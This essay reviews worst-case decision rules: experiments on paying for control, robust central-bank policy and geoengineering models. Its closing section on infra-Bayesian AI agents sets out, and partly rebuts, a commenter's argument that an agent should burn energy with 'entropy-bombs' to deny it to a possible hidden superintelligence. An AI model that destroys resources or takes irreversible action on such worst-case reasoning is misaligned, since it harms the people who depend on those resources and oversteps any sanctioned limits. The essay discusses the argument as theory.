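In *Portfolio Choice and Risk Attitudes* (2010), Charness and Gneezy tested whether people would pay for known odds and for a kind of control. They gave students 100 points to keep or invest in a gamble with an even chance of paying two and a half times the stake. In some groups, a die decided the gamble, and the student could roll it or let the experimenter do so. In others, the student drew a ball from a bag and could choose a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls or one with an unknown mix.

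| | Chose it when free | Chose it for a fee of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling the die oneself | 25 of 37 (68%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Drawing from the bag with known odds | 18 of 25 (72%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |

Most people would pay for known odds, but hardly anyone would pay to roll the die. Paying for known odds was unnecessary, because people could get an even chance from the unknown bag by tossing a coin to choose their winning colour. The result for the die is weaker evidence than it seems, because rolling it could not change the odds, and a worst-case planner would not pay for control that has no effect.

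Other experiments have found that people pay to make decisions themselves. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), subjects chose between an asset that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid if their partner did. They gave up some expected earnings to rely on themselves. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) replicated this with a different task, and found that subjects on average preferred their own answer even when they thought their partner's was more likely to be right. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) offered people the right to make a completely uninformed decision, and those who believed deciding for themselves would improve their chances paid more for that right.

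These results show a preference for autonomy, which does not quite support the argument about control. A subject who bets on her own answer makes her payoff independent of her partner, but he can still do everything he could before, so in the terms used here she has withdrawn from him without controlling him.

Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, came closer to comparing control with hedging. They gave each subject £10 and a risk of losing all of it. In six sessions, subjects bid in an auction to reduce the probability of the loss to zero, as a perfect burglar alarm would. In six others, they bid to reduce the size of the loss to zero, as a perfect safe would. The alarm is a form of control and the safe is a hedge. Each subject bid on four risks with known probabilities, from 3% to 80%, and on four with vague probabilities.

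An earlier experiment by Shogren found that people pay more to prevent a loss than to cover it. But his subjects won extra money if no loss occurred, so prevention was worth more. Di Mauro and Maffioletti removed that bonus, and the difference disappeared. Vague probabilities had only a weak effect on the bids, whereas a worst-case bidder would have bid as if the highest probability were the true one. Ozdemir (2007), in *Valuation of Self-Insurance and Self-Protection under Ambiguity*, ran a similar comparison in which the size of the loss was vague. She also found no difference between prevention and cover, and only 6% of her subjects behaved as the worst-case rule predicts.

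This is modest evidence against the idea that people especially want control when the odds are unknown. However, the losses in these experiments came from a lottery, so bettors had no opponent to disarm. None of the experiments let bettors pay to fill the urn themselves or to limit what a hostile person could put in it, so they didn't test the incentive to control an opponent. The experiment on preventive war, discussed with the invasion of Iraq, comes closer because its players can attack each other.

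Dominiak and Duersch's malevolent treatment would be easy to adapt to test how much people would pay to control the urn. Suppose a winning bet pays 4 euros and the urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A worst-case bettor can count on an average of 1.33 euros by betting on red. She would pay up to 1.33 euros to make all 20 of the other balls black and bet on black, and so would someone who assumed that black and yellow were equally likely. If the rules allowed bets only on black, the worst-case bettor could count on nothing without control and would pay up to 2.67 euros for it, while the other bettor would still pay up to 1.33. An experiment that also allowed bets on red could therefore fail to detect the extra value that worst-case bettors place on control.

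## A central bank that doubts its own model

Unlike bettors in the laboratory, who could rarely change the odds they faced, a central bank can influence the economy it is unsure about. When inflation rises above its target, the bank can raise its interest rate to bring inflation down, but it doesn't know exactly how well this will work or how long the inflation would last otherwise. It can respond strongly, so that shocks move the economy less, or gently, to limit the damage from using a tool it doesn't fully understand. Economists have worked out the worst-case rule for many versions of this problem, and it calls for a strong response in some and a gentle one in others.

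### Brainard's principle

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how strongly a bank should respond if it is unsure of its instrument's effect but can put probabilities on it. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), reduces the problem to one equation:

$$y = x - (k+e)\,r$$

Here $x$ is how far inflation would be from target if the bank did nothing, $r$ is the change in the interest rate, and $y$ is how far inflation ends up from target. The bank's best estimate is that a rise of one point lowers inflation by $k$, and $e$ is the error in that estimate. The bank wants to minimize the average of $y^2$, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad.

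A bank that knew $e$ to be zero would set $r = x/k$ and hit its target. If $e$ instead has an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average loss and the best response are

$$E[y^2] = (x-kr)^2 + \sigma^2 r^2, \qquad r = \frac{x}{k+\sigma^2/k}$$

The first term of the loss is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance the bank adds by acting, which grows with the size of its response. Suppose $k$ is 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. A bank that tries to offset the whole shock has an average loss of $0.25x^2$. If it offsets only 80% of the shock, it misses its target on average, but its average loss falls to $0.20x^2$.

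This is Brainard's principle that a bank unsure of its instrument's effect should respond less than one that is sure. Barlevy points out that people sometimes cite it as a general rule for coping with uncertainty, although Brainard limited it to certain kinds. For example, an unseen shock to inflation that is unrelated to the instrument adds the same amount to the loss whatever the bank does, so it gives the bank no reason to respond less.

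The principle arises because a larger response reduces the bank's exposure to the shock but increases its exposure to errors about its own instrument. It doesn't depend on a worst-case rule or an opponent. The farmer faced a similar problem when she was unsure whether she could seize the dam.

### Stronger responses under robust control

Around 2000, several economists replaced Brainard's probabilities with the worst-case rule and got the opposite result. Thomas Sargent, one of the first, found in 1999 that a bank worried about persistent errors in its model should respond more aggressively than a bank that trusted its model.

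*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) uses two equations estimated from postwar American data. One links changes in inflation to the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. The other links the output gap to the inflation-adjusted interest rate. The central bank follows a rule of the kind proposed by the economist John Taylor, setting its interest rate at a fixed multiple of inflation plus a fixed multiple of the output gap. Taylor's own multiples were 1.5 and 0.5.

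A bank that trusts the model should use multiples of 2.71 and 1.58. If it guards against the worst combination of shocks and modelling errors, with a limit only on their average squared size, the multiples rise to 6.42 and 2.75. Onatski and Stock explain that one of the worst situations for a bank is an economy that is unstable if left alone and hardly responds to interest rates. A strong response limits the damage there, but causes more volatility if the original model was about right.

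They did not find this for every kind of error. As they narrowed the errors the bank had to consider, the recommended rules became less aggressive. They also studied a simpler economy in which the bank doubts only how strongly output affects inflation. In that economy, the rules that were best without any doubt could already withstand errors as large as any rule could, so the bank had no need to respond more strongly.

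Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, used a model in which households and firms look ahead and large swings in the interest rate are harmful in themselves. The bank knows only the ranges for how strongly spending responds to the interest rate and how strongly prices respond to demand. Giannoni treated this as a game in which a "malevolent Nature" picks the values within those ranges that hurt the bank most. With the multiple on the output gap held at 0.5, the multiple on inflation rises from 2.22 to 8.29.

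The stronger rule lowers the bank's worst-case loss by about 8%, from 3.30 to 3.02. If the usual estimates are right, however, it raises the loss by about the same percentage, from 2.28 to 2.46.

In Giannoni's numerical example, the worst-case values are those at which shocks have the largest effects on inflation and output. The same values also make the interest rate more powerful. His bank responds strongly because it fears powerful shocks, while Onatski and Stock explain the strong response by a weak instrument. Because the two papers give different reasons for a strong response, it is harder to attribute that response to the worst-case rule itself.

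### Vague doubts and specific ones

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had responded to inflation and output much more gently than most models implied it should. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, asked whether doubt about the model could explain this. They estimated a small model of the American economy and worked out simple rules for banks with different doubts about it. The rules below, apart from the Federal Reserve's own, are for a bank that cares more about output than about inflation. The responses include the effects that build up over time.

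| What the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to the output gap | Loss if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it trusts the model) | 6.6 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Unspecified errors, limited in total | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Unspecified errors, limited in each period | 8.8 | 21.9 | 6.6 |
| Errors in every equation that change over time | 3.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| A one-time change in how long output shocks last | 2.0 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
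| The Federal Reserve's estimated rule | 2.6 | 0.8 | 7.6 |

Compared with a bank that trusts its model, a bank that cannot say where its model is wrong mostly responds more strongly, while one that doubts particular features of the model responds less strongly. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen conclude that "the denser the fog" of uncertainty, the greater the tendency towards decisive action. A bank that worries about a one-time change in how long output shocks last would behave almost exactly as the Federal Reserve did, but this does not show that such a worry caused the Federal Reserve's behavior.

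Part of the difference between the two groups of rules may come from a change of goal, which weakens the comparison. For unspecified errors, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen looked for the rule with the best guaranteed performance. This was too hard to compute for specific errors, so they looked instead for the rule that would keep the economy stable under the largest possible errors. Stability is a less demanding goal than low losses, and some of the gentler rules performed badly when the model was right.

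### Why the response strengthens or weakens

Barlevy's models are simple enough to show where the difference comes from. He begins with Brainard's equation but has the bank follow the worst-case rule. The bank knows only that $e$ lies between a negative lowest value $\underline{e}$ and a positive highest value $\bar{e}$.

For any response, the largest miss occurs at one end of the range. If the instrument is as weak as it could be, the bank does too little and inflation stays above target. If it is as strong as it could be, the bank does too much. The best response makes these two misses equal in size:

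$$r = \frac{x}{k + (\underline{e}+\bar{e})/2} \quad \text{if } \underline{e} > -k, \qquad r = 0 \quad \text{if } \underline{e} < -k$$

The second case applies when raising the interest rate might raise inflation instead of lowering it. In the table, $k$ is 1, so a bank without doubts would choose $r = x$. The last column is for an expected-utility bank that considers every value in the range equally likely.

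| Range of $e$ | Effect of a one-point rise | Worst-case response | Largest miss | Expected-utility response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.8 | $0.83x$ | $0.5x$ | $0.77x$ |
| −0.8 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.4 | $1.25x$ | $0.75x$ | $1.05x$ |
| −1.2 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.4 | 0 | $x$ | $0.62x$ |

In the first row, the bank is more likely to underestimate the instrument's strength than to overestimate it, so it responds less than it would without doubts. In the second, the greater danger is that the instrument is too weak, so the bank responds more. In the third, any response could make things worse, so the bank does nothing. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, explains this with an imaginary "evil agent" who can choose the instrument's effect. If the agent can set the effect to zero, acting cannot help the bank, and if the agent can also reverse the effect, acting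 can hurt the bank.

In every row, the expected-utility bank departs from $r = x$ in the same direction as the worst-case bank, so the worst-case rule is not the sole cause of the departure. Barlevy's main point is that doubt can make a bank bolder or more timid depending on what it doubts, and in particular on whether errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other.

The rule still makes some difference. As long as the worst-case bank is sure that its instrument works in the right direction, it responds more strongly than the expected-utility bank. With a symmetric range, such as −0.5 to 0.5, it responds in full, while the expected-utility bank cuts its response to $0.92x$, as Brainard's principle recommends. Once the worst-case bank doubts the direction, it stops responding, while the expected-utility bank still offsets more than half of the shock.

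To match the worst-case bank in the first row, an expected-utility bank would have to put a probability of 75% on the weakest effect and 25% on the strongest. In the second row, it would have to put 87.5% on the weakest. The worst-case bank therefore acts as if its instrument were probably weak, which is why it moves the instrument further than a bank that gives the whole range equal weight.

Barlevy's next model concerns the fear of persistent shocks that Sargent studied. The bank now knows exactly what its instrument does but does not know how long shocks last. Each period, a fraction $\rho$ of the last period's shock remains, and a new random shock arrives. The bank sees only the last period's shock and must set its interest rate at a fixed multiple $a$ of it. If it knew $\rho$, it would set $a = \rho$. Otherwise, its avoidable loss in each period is proportional to

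$$\frac{(\rho-a)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The numerator is the square of the bank's mistake. The denominator shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1, because persistent shocks accumulate and the same mistake applies to a larger total.

Suppose the bank knows only that $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 0.9. Setting $a$ at 0.7, the middle of the range, would give it an avoidable loss of 0.21 if $\rho$ were 0.9 but only 0.05 if $\rho$ were 0.5. The bank equalises the two losses at about 0.09 by raising $a$ to about 0.77. It therefore responds more strongly than it would if it knew $\rho$ to be 0.7.

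An expected-utility bank that thought every value of $\rho$ in the range equally likely would choose 0.74, also above the middle. If it thought $\rho$ was either 0.5 or 0.9, with even odds, it would choose 0.82 and respond more strongly than the worst-case bank. It would match the worst-case bank if it thought the more persistent process was only about 33% likely. A bank can therefore respond strongly here without being unusually pessimistic or imagining an opponent.

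In Barlevy's last model, based on Giannoni's, a shock pushes up inflation, and the bank can bring it down only by letting output fall below its target. The bank doesn't know how much output it would have to give up. If it lowers inflation at all, the worst case is always that a given reduction requires the largest possible loss of output, whereas in the first two models the bank had to balance opposite dangers. The bank plans for that worst case, so it protects output more and lets inflation rise further.

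The bank stabilises output more aggressively and inflation less aggressively, so whether its policy counts as aggressive depends on the goal. An expected-utility bank with symmetric beliefs about the trade-off would again adjust its policy in the same direction, because an unexpectedly bad trade-off raises its loss by more than a favourable surprise of the same size lowers it.

In 2021, Grasso and Traficante extended Giannoni's model to a bank that also measures the economy's potential output imperfectly. They found that doubt generally strengthens the bank's response, and that its response to inflation usually grows as it becomes less confident in its measurements. But they also found that a bank that cares a great deal about the output gap and has little confidence in its estimate may mistake a rise in demand for a rise in what the economy can produce, and cut its interest rate when it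 would otherwise raise it.

Onatski and Stock had found a much smaller effect when they added random measurement errors to their model. Their most robust rule became slightly less aggressive, and its multiple on inflation fell from 6.41 to between 5.84 and 6.23 in all but the most extreme case. Their bank knew how noisy its data were, which may explain why noise did not make it respond more strongly.

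### Large changes for tiny gains

In Barlevy's first model, the worst-case bank can change its policy abruptly for almost no benefit. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the highest possible value of $e$ is 1.4. If the lowest possible value is −0.99, a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by at least 0.01, and the bank responds with $0.83x$. If it is −1.01, the same rise might increase inflation by 0.01, and the bank does nothing.

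By stopping, the bank reduces its largest possible miss by less than 1%, from $1.008x$ to $x$. But if its original estimate was right, it now misses its target by $x$, when it could have missed by only $0.17x$. Brainard's bank never does this, because it reduces its response smoothly as its doubts grow.

Barlevy accepts that this aspect of the rule has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog" quality. He replies that a dire pessimist would be comfortable with it, and that others may reasonably prefer a different rule when policy has little effect on the worst case but a large effect on everything else.

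The economist Lars Svensson makes a broader version of the objection. The models at the edges of the bank's set can determine its policy, even though they might turn out to be very unlikely if we assigned probabilities to them. Barlevy replies that nobody can call the worst case unlikely without the probabilities that the bank says it lacks. He adds that a policy that is best in the worst case is usually close to the best in similar cases, and that no policy does well in every case.

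This reply works for a bank that has no idea which values are more plausible, but few banks are in that position. As Barlevy acknowledges, a bank would normally get its range from past data by rejecting values too far from its estimate. The data that lead it to reject −1.02 also make −1.01 much less plausible than zero. A bank that treats every value inside the range alike ignores this information. The entropy penalty avoids this problem because it has no sharp boundary.

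In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims rejects the worst-case rule as a standard for good decisions. He regards such methods as "appealing shortcut approximations" to expected utility, not improvements on it. Barlevy reports Sims's objection that the rule can violate the sure-thing principle, under which an agent that would prefer one action to another whatever the answer to some question should also prefer it before learning the answer. Someone who violates this principle may accept a series of bets that is almost certain to lose money.

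Barlevy answers that this is a matter of taste. Many people avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's experiments, and if a policymaker who understands the consequences still wants to guard against the worst case, nobody can prove the policymaker wrong. He also notes that expected-utility agents are open to some losing bets too. But a central bank decides for millions of other people, so its officials' dislike of unknown odds seems a weak justification for a policy likely to leave those people worse off.

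Sims does see a use for the rule. A policymaker can work out the robust policy, find the beliefs that would justify it, and judge if they are reasonable. Whether the bank's range begins at −0.99 or −1.01, an expected-utility bank would choose the same policy as the worst-case bank only if it were about 99.6% sure that its instrument had the lowest possible effect, which is almost none. The beliefs needed to justify the response of $0.83x$ are therefore as extreme as those needed to justify doing nothing, although the response looks sensible.

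### What a stronger response controls

A strong response to inflation is control in a limited sense, because it reduces the effect shocks can have on the economy. In Giannoni's worst case, the stronger rule cuts his measure of variability from 0.41 to 0.10 for inflation and from 11.6 to 2.8 for output. In return, the bank accepts more variability in the interest rate it sets, from 9.8 to 11.8.

The bank still faces the same shocks, and its set of models does not shrink, unlike that of the planner who strengthened a road. The bank is more like a driver who steers harder in a crosswind, which keeps the car closer to its lane without weakening the wind.

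Doing nothing, on the other hand, hedges against the bank's own instrument. It removes all exposure to $e$ but leaves the bank fully exposed to $x$. Because this option is always available and needs no preparation, serious doubt about the direction of the instrument's effect can stop the bank from acting at all.

The analogy with removing another party's options has a more basic problem. The bank's opponent is imaginary, and the bank uses only an instrument it already has. Higher interest rates impose costs on borrowers, who may put off buying a house or expanding a business, but the bank gains nothing from limiting their choices as such. Households and firms in Giannoni's model anticipate the bank's policy and adjust their spending and prices, but they do not retaliate or try to weaken the bank.

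A closer equivalent to seizing the dam would be for the bank to set prices itself, so that firms could no longer raise them. None of these models includes that option, so we can't learn from them whether planning for the worst would lead the bank to want such powers.

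## Planners deciding whether to cool the planet

Governments could control the climate directly through solar radiation management, although nobody has yet tried it on a large scale. They would spray sulfur into the lower stratosphere, where it would form particles that reflect some sunlight back into space. Volcanoes sometimes do the same, and Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. But the sulfur might damage the ozone layer or disrupt rainfall. The main alternative is abatement, or emitting less greenhouse gas.

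Doda (2014) found that geoengineering would be tempting unless its direct and indirect costs were large, but that substantial abatement would be worthwhile even if geoengineering were free. In *Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (2019), the best amount of cooling depends strongly on its benefits and side effects. A planner who fears the worst about those side effects could therefore decide very differently from one who trusts the usual estimates.

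### Two countries under one sky

Manoussi, Xepapadeas and Emmerling (2018), in *Climate engineering under deep uncertainty*, study two identical countries that each choose how much to emit and how much sulfur to spray. The global temperature $T$ changes according to

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \lambda(E_1+E_2) + \phi(z_1+z_2) - \delta T$$

where $E_i$ is a country's emissions and $z_i$ is the sulfur it sprays. Emissions warm the planet ($\lambda$ is positive), sulfur cools it ($\phi$ is negative), and some heat escapes. Each country benefits from its own emissions, pays for its own spraying, and suffers damage that grows with the square of the rise in temperature.

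It also suffers side effects equal to $\zeta u_i(z_1+z_2)$, where $\zeta$ converts them into money. Because they depend on the total amount of sulfur, each country is harmed by what the other sprays. The harm per unit, $u_i$, changes over time:

$$du_i = \big[k(z_1+z_2) - m u_i + \sigma h_i\big]\,dt + \sigma\, dW_i$$

More spraying raises the harm per unit, adaptation lowers it at the rate $m$, and $dW_i$ is random noise. The imaginary opponent chooses $h_i$, which raises the harm, and incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta h_i^2$, a version of the entropy penalty. A low $\theta$ therefore means that the country seriously doubts its model.

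The opponent cannot change the temperature equation. The countries know how much their emissions warm the planet and how much the sulfur cools it, and they are uncertain only about the side effects.

Manoussi and colleagues solve the model both for a single planner who maximises the two countries' combined welfare and for countries that each maximise their own, given what the other does. When these decision-makers have no doubts about the model, the long-run results are as follows.

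| | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions by each country (billion tonnes) | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Sulfur sprayed by each country (million tonnes) | 1.99 | 2.42 |
| Global temperature (°C) | 14.7 | 15.5 |

Countries that act alone ignore the harm they do to each other, so they both emit and spray more.

As doubt about the side effects grows, countries spray less sulfur, whether they cooperate or act alone. They also cut emissions, since they can rely less on sulfur to keep the temperature down. Spraying falls slightly faster when countries act alone, so Manoussi and colleagues conclude that doubt could bring selfish and cooperative behavior closer together.

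The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. Manoussi and colleagues report side effects of about 15% of global output without cooperation and less than 5% with it. But side effects in their model grow roughly with the square of total spraying, so 22% more sulfur should make them about 50% larger, not three times as large. Their temperature equation and listed parameters also imply about 19.6°C without cooperation, not 15.5°C.

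### When one country is more confident

If the countries act alone, the one that trusts its model more sprays much more than the other. Each country has less reason to spray when the other sprays more, so the doubtful country's restraint encourages the confident one. Total spraying tends to be higher than when both are equally confident. The doubtful country ends up with side effects from the other country's spraying that it would have preferred to avoid. Economists call this "free driving", by analogy with free riding.

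If doubt is so strong that $\theta$ falls below a "breakdown point", the opponent can do unlimited harm despite the penalty, and no policy is best. This point is $\beta\sigma^2/k^2$ for a country acting alone and half that for a cooperative planner, where $\beta$ measures the cost of spraying. Manoussi and colleagues give the values as 0.22 and 0.11, but their parameters imply 0.022 and 0.011. The lower values also fit better with their results, which include a solution for a country acting alone at $\theta = 0.07$.

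They show that a country too doubtful to find a policy alone could find one by cooperating with a more confident country. This result follows from their assumption that a joint planner faces a single distortion and adds the two countries' penalties together, so it is weak evidence that cooperation would help real governments with serious doubts.

### Why the location of the doubt matters

The side effects are the product of $u_i$ and the total amount of sulfur, so they are zero if nobody sprays, however high the opponent pushes $u_i$. Not spraying therefore protects the countries completely from the only thing they doubt, and doubt can only be a reason to spray less. Barlevy's central bank similarly did less when it feared the effects of its own instrument, but it did more when it feared that shocks would last.

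A simpler problem shows what could happen if the planner also had doubts about warming. Suppose the temperature will rise by 3°C unless she prevents $x$ degrees of warming through abatement and offsets $z$ degrees with sulfur. She wants to minimize

$$a(3-x-z)^2 + sz + 2x^2$$

where $a$ is the harm from warming and $s$ is the side effects of each degree of cooling. Her best estimates are that $a$ is 1 and $s$ is 2.

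| What she fears | Abatement | Cooling | Warming that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5°C | 1.5°C | 1°C |
| Side effects up to 50% worse | 0.75°C | 0.75°C | 1.5°C |
| Harm from warming up to twice as bad | 0.5°C | 2°C | 0.5°C |
| Both | 0.75°C | 1.5°C | 0.75°C |

Fear of the side effects alone halves the cooling, while fear of warming alone increases it by a third. With both fears, the planner cools the planet exactly as much as she would with neither. With other numbers, the two fears would still have opposite effects but might not cancel exactly. As in the dam example, an expected-utility planner who believed that $a$ and $s$ took their highest values would make the same choices.

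No robust-control model seems to both offer the planner solar radiation management and put the doubt in the warming. Several papers leave out solar radiation management and place the doubt elsewhere. In *An integral transformation approach to differential games*, Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues (2025) model a richer and a poorer country that can reduce greenhouse gases, for example by planting forests or capturing carbon. A "malevolent player" chooses how much harm warming does, and greater doubt about that harm leads to lower temperatures. As with sulfur, doubt also brings cooperative and non-cooperative policies closer together, but here it does so by making both countries do more about warming.

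Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang compared three sources of uncertainty in one model. Their planner gives extra weight to models that predict bad outcomes, but doesn't consider only the worst one. According to KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, a planner without these uncertainties cuts emissions by 51.5%. The cut rises to 56.9% if she is unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions and to 54.1% if she is unsure how much damage warming does. It falls to 48.8% if she is unsure how much abatement costs.

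The decision rule may matter less. The EDHEC Climate Institute describes a model in which the planner is unsure about economic growth or the cost of abatement. A gradual increase in abatement was better than a steep one under both the worst-case rule and maximax, which considers only the best case.

### Doubt about a new technology

Doubt about an intervention does not always lead to less of it. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) study a planner who chooses emissions, ordinary investment, and spending on research into a technology that would end emissions. More research makes a breakthrough more likely in any given year but cannot guarantee one. The planner also doesn't know how severe the damage from high temperatures would be, but may find out as the planet warms.

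Barnett and colleagues introduced the planner's doubts one at a time, then all together. These are the results for the stronger of the two levels of doubt they focus on.

| What the planner doubts | Research spending (share of output) | Emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63% | 9.32 |
| How temperature responds to emissions | 0.64% | 9.31 |
| How much damage warming does | 0.71% | 9.27 |
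| How productive ordinary investment is | 0.58% | 9.33 |
| How well research works | 2.23% | 8.79 |
| All of these | 3.34% | 8.48 |

A planner with the stronger level of doubt about everything cuts emissions by 9% but spends more than five times as much on research. With the weaker level, emissions fall by 3% and research spending rises to 1.44% of output. Most of the increase in research spending comes from the planner's doubt about the research itself.

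Barnett and colleagues explain this by two opposing forces. Suppose a breakthrough would make the planner better off by $\Delta$, and $\xi$ is the penalty on the opponent. The planner then values a small increase in the rate at which breakthroughs arrive at

$$\xi\left(1-e^{-\Delta/\xi}\right)$$

per unit of increase. This is always less than $\Delta$, because the opponent makes success seem less likely. In a version of the model where research is the only thing in doubt, the median wait for a breakthrough rises from about 33 years to 66 in the planner's worst case. That makes research less attractive.

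But $\Delta$ also grows as the planner becomes more pessimistic, because a world without the technology looks much worse to her, while a world with it gives her less to fear. Over a wide range, this second effect is stronger. It cannot stay stronger indefinitely, since the value of the increase can never exceed $\xi$. In the same simplified version, research spending rises from 0.75% of output without doubt to 2.88% when $\xi$ is 0.01, then falls to 1.55% when $\xi$ is 0.007.

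A planner can avoid the side effects of sulfur by not spraying it, but skipping research does not avoid the warming. The worst the opponent can do to a research programme is make it fail, which wastes the money. Like strengthening a road, a breakthrough would also make the severity of future damage irrelevant, because emissions would stop. A worst-case planner therefore has a strong reason to pay for control.

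Barnett and colleagues point out that for some of their results, the two levels of doubt are equivalent to risk aversion of 11 and 21 in a standard finance model. Both values are high, so the planner who greatly increases research spending is a very cautious one.

### Whether abatement is control

Compared with a world in which nobody burns fossil fuels, abatement is a withdrawal. It resembles the knapsack set in robust optimisation, where a planner who does less faces a milder worst case. If abatement counts as leaving the climate alone and spraying as taking control of it, the results on sulfur would favor the view that worst-case planners withdraw.

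However, abatement also changes what the climate will do, compared with the path the world is on. In the temperature equation used by Manoussi and colleagues, cutting emissions and adding sulfur have the same kind of effect, so both count as control. Abatement looks safer in their model because they treat its costs and effects as certain. Liu, Wang and Zhang's planner, who was unsure of its cost, abated less.

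Adaptation is a clearer example of a hedge. A sea wall reduces the damage from a warmer climate without cooling it. *When, and how, to be precautious* (Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas, 2011) models a government that is unsure how pollution accumulates. If its level of adaptation is fixed, greater doubt makes it cut emissions more. If it can choose both adaptation and emissions cuts, greater doubt always makes it invest more in adaptation, but it may cut emissions less when adaptation is cheap enough. A hedge can therefore replace control. But when Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2012) applied the theory to a calibrated climate model in *Pollution control with uncertain stock dynamics*, they judged this substitution very unlikely. For climate change, their planner would usually respond to greater doubt by adapting more and cutting emissions more.

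None of these models lets one country stop another from emitting or spraying, but a country with serious doubts about sulfur might well want that power. Refusing to spray protects it from its own sulfur but not from its neighbour's. The worse it believes the side effects could be, the more it should value a veto, so the doubt that makes it cautious about its own intervention could also give it a reason to control someone else's.

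## An infra-Bayesian agent that might burn resources to deny them to "Murphy"

In the climate models, the imaginary opponent could worsen only the quantities the planner was uncertain about. A critic of infra-Bayesianism, a recent theory of learning, imagined an opponent limited only by the energy it could reach, and concluded that an agent planning for the worst case should destroy energy to keep the opponent from using it.

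Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor. She wanted to prove that advanced AI systems would behave well, but existing theories of learning mostly assume that one of the agent's hypotheses about the world is exactly true.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses that each assign probabilities to everything it might observe, and it shifts weight towards the ones that predict well. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), point out that the list cannot include a complete description of the world. The world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents that are more complex, so a complete description would be too complex for the agent to use.

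They therefore let each hypothesis be a set of models. Kosoy gave the podcast host Daniel Filan the example of an endless sequence of bits. If an agent suspects that every second bit is zero but has no idea about the rest, its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which every second bit is zero.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set, treating the remaining bits as coin tosses. Kosoy answered that if those bits aren't really like coin tosses, the agent may fail to learn even about the bits that follow a simple rule. An agent that takes the worst case over the set is guaranteed at least the lowest average payoff it would get in any world in the set, provided that the true world is one of them.

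The agent also has a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across them:

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_i \zeta_i\, \min_{p\in P_i} E_p[u(a)]$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of models that makes up hypothesis $i$, $\zeta_i$ is the prior probability of that hypothesis, and $a$ is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst model "Murphy". The formula describes an ordinary expected-utility agent if every set contains a single model, and it reduces to the worst-case rule if there is only one hypothesis.

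The hardest part of the theory was working out how the agent should update its beliefs. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is playing one of two games, but it has no probabilities for which one. In the first game, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed. In the second, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

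| Plan | First game | Second game | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that landed | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The better plan is always to say "tails". But once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 1 in one game and nothing in the other, so an agent that considered only future rewards would have no reason to stick to the plan. To solve this, the agent records, for each model, what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. When the agent includes those amounts, "tails" still has the higher minimum. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form.

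### The argument for burning energy

The objection comes from a commenter who had read the introduction and asked what could limit Murphy in a way that depended on the agent's actions. A rule that every second bit is zero limits Murphy equally whatever the agent does. A rule that the world must always be a legal chess position doesn't help either, because Murphy can answer any move with a position in which the agent is in checkmate. If Murphy can always bring about the worst outcome, every action has the same score and the agent has no basis for choosing.

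The commenter answered that limited resources would make a difference. Suppose that nobody can flip a bit without using up one of four special bits. Each time the agent flips a bit, Murphy has one fewer special bit to use. The agent then seems to gain from using up special bits even if it has no other reason to flip anything.

The commenter then applied the same reasoning to energy. An agent can never rule out a hidden superintelligence that wants the opposite of everything the agent wants. Even a superintelligence needs energy to do harm, so it can do less harm when less energy is nearby. The commenter argued that preventing the worst possible act is worth as much as enabling the best one, and concluded that the agent should set off "entropy-bombs", presumably devices that turn useful energy into waste heat.

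This is the clearest form of the argument for control, because the agent has nothing to gain from the energy and destroys it only so that nobody else can use it.

### The reply

A researcher on the project answered that Murphy only personifies the minimum in the formula, so it has no energy to lose. Without the talk of Murphy, the objection is about whether an agent should spend resources to guard against bad outcomes, which is ordinary risk aversion.

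This is right about Murphy but not about the hidden superintelligence, which is a being inside some of the agent's models, like the farmer's upstream neighbour, and does need energy. The theory allows for such a being because each plan has its own set of possible futures, and a plan that burns energy can have a smaller set. The researcher accepted that an agent could hold such a hypothesis.

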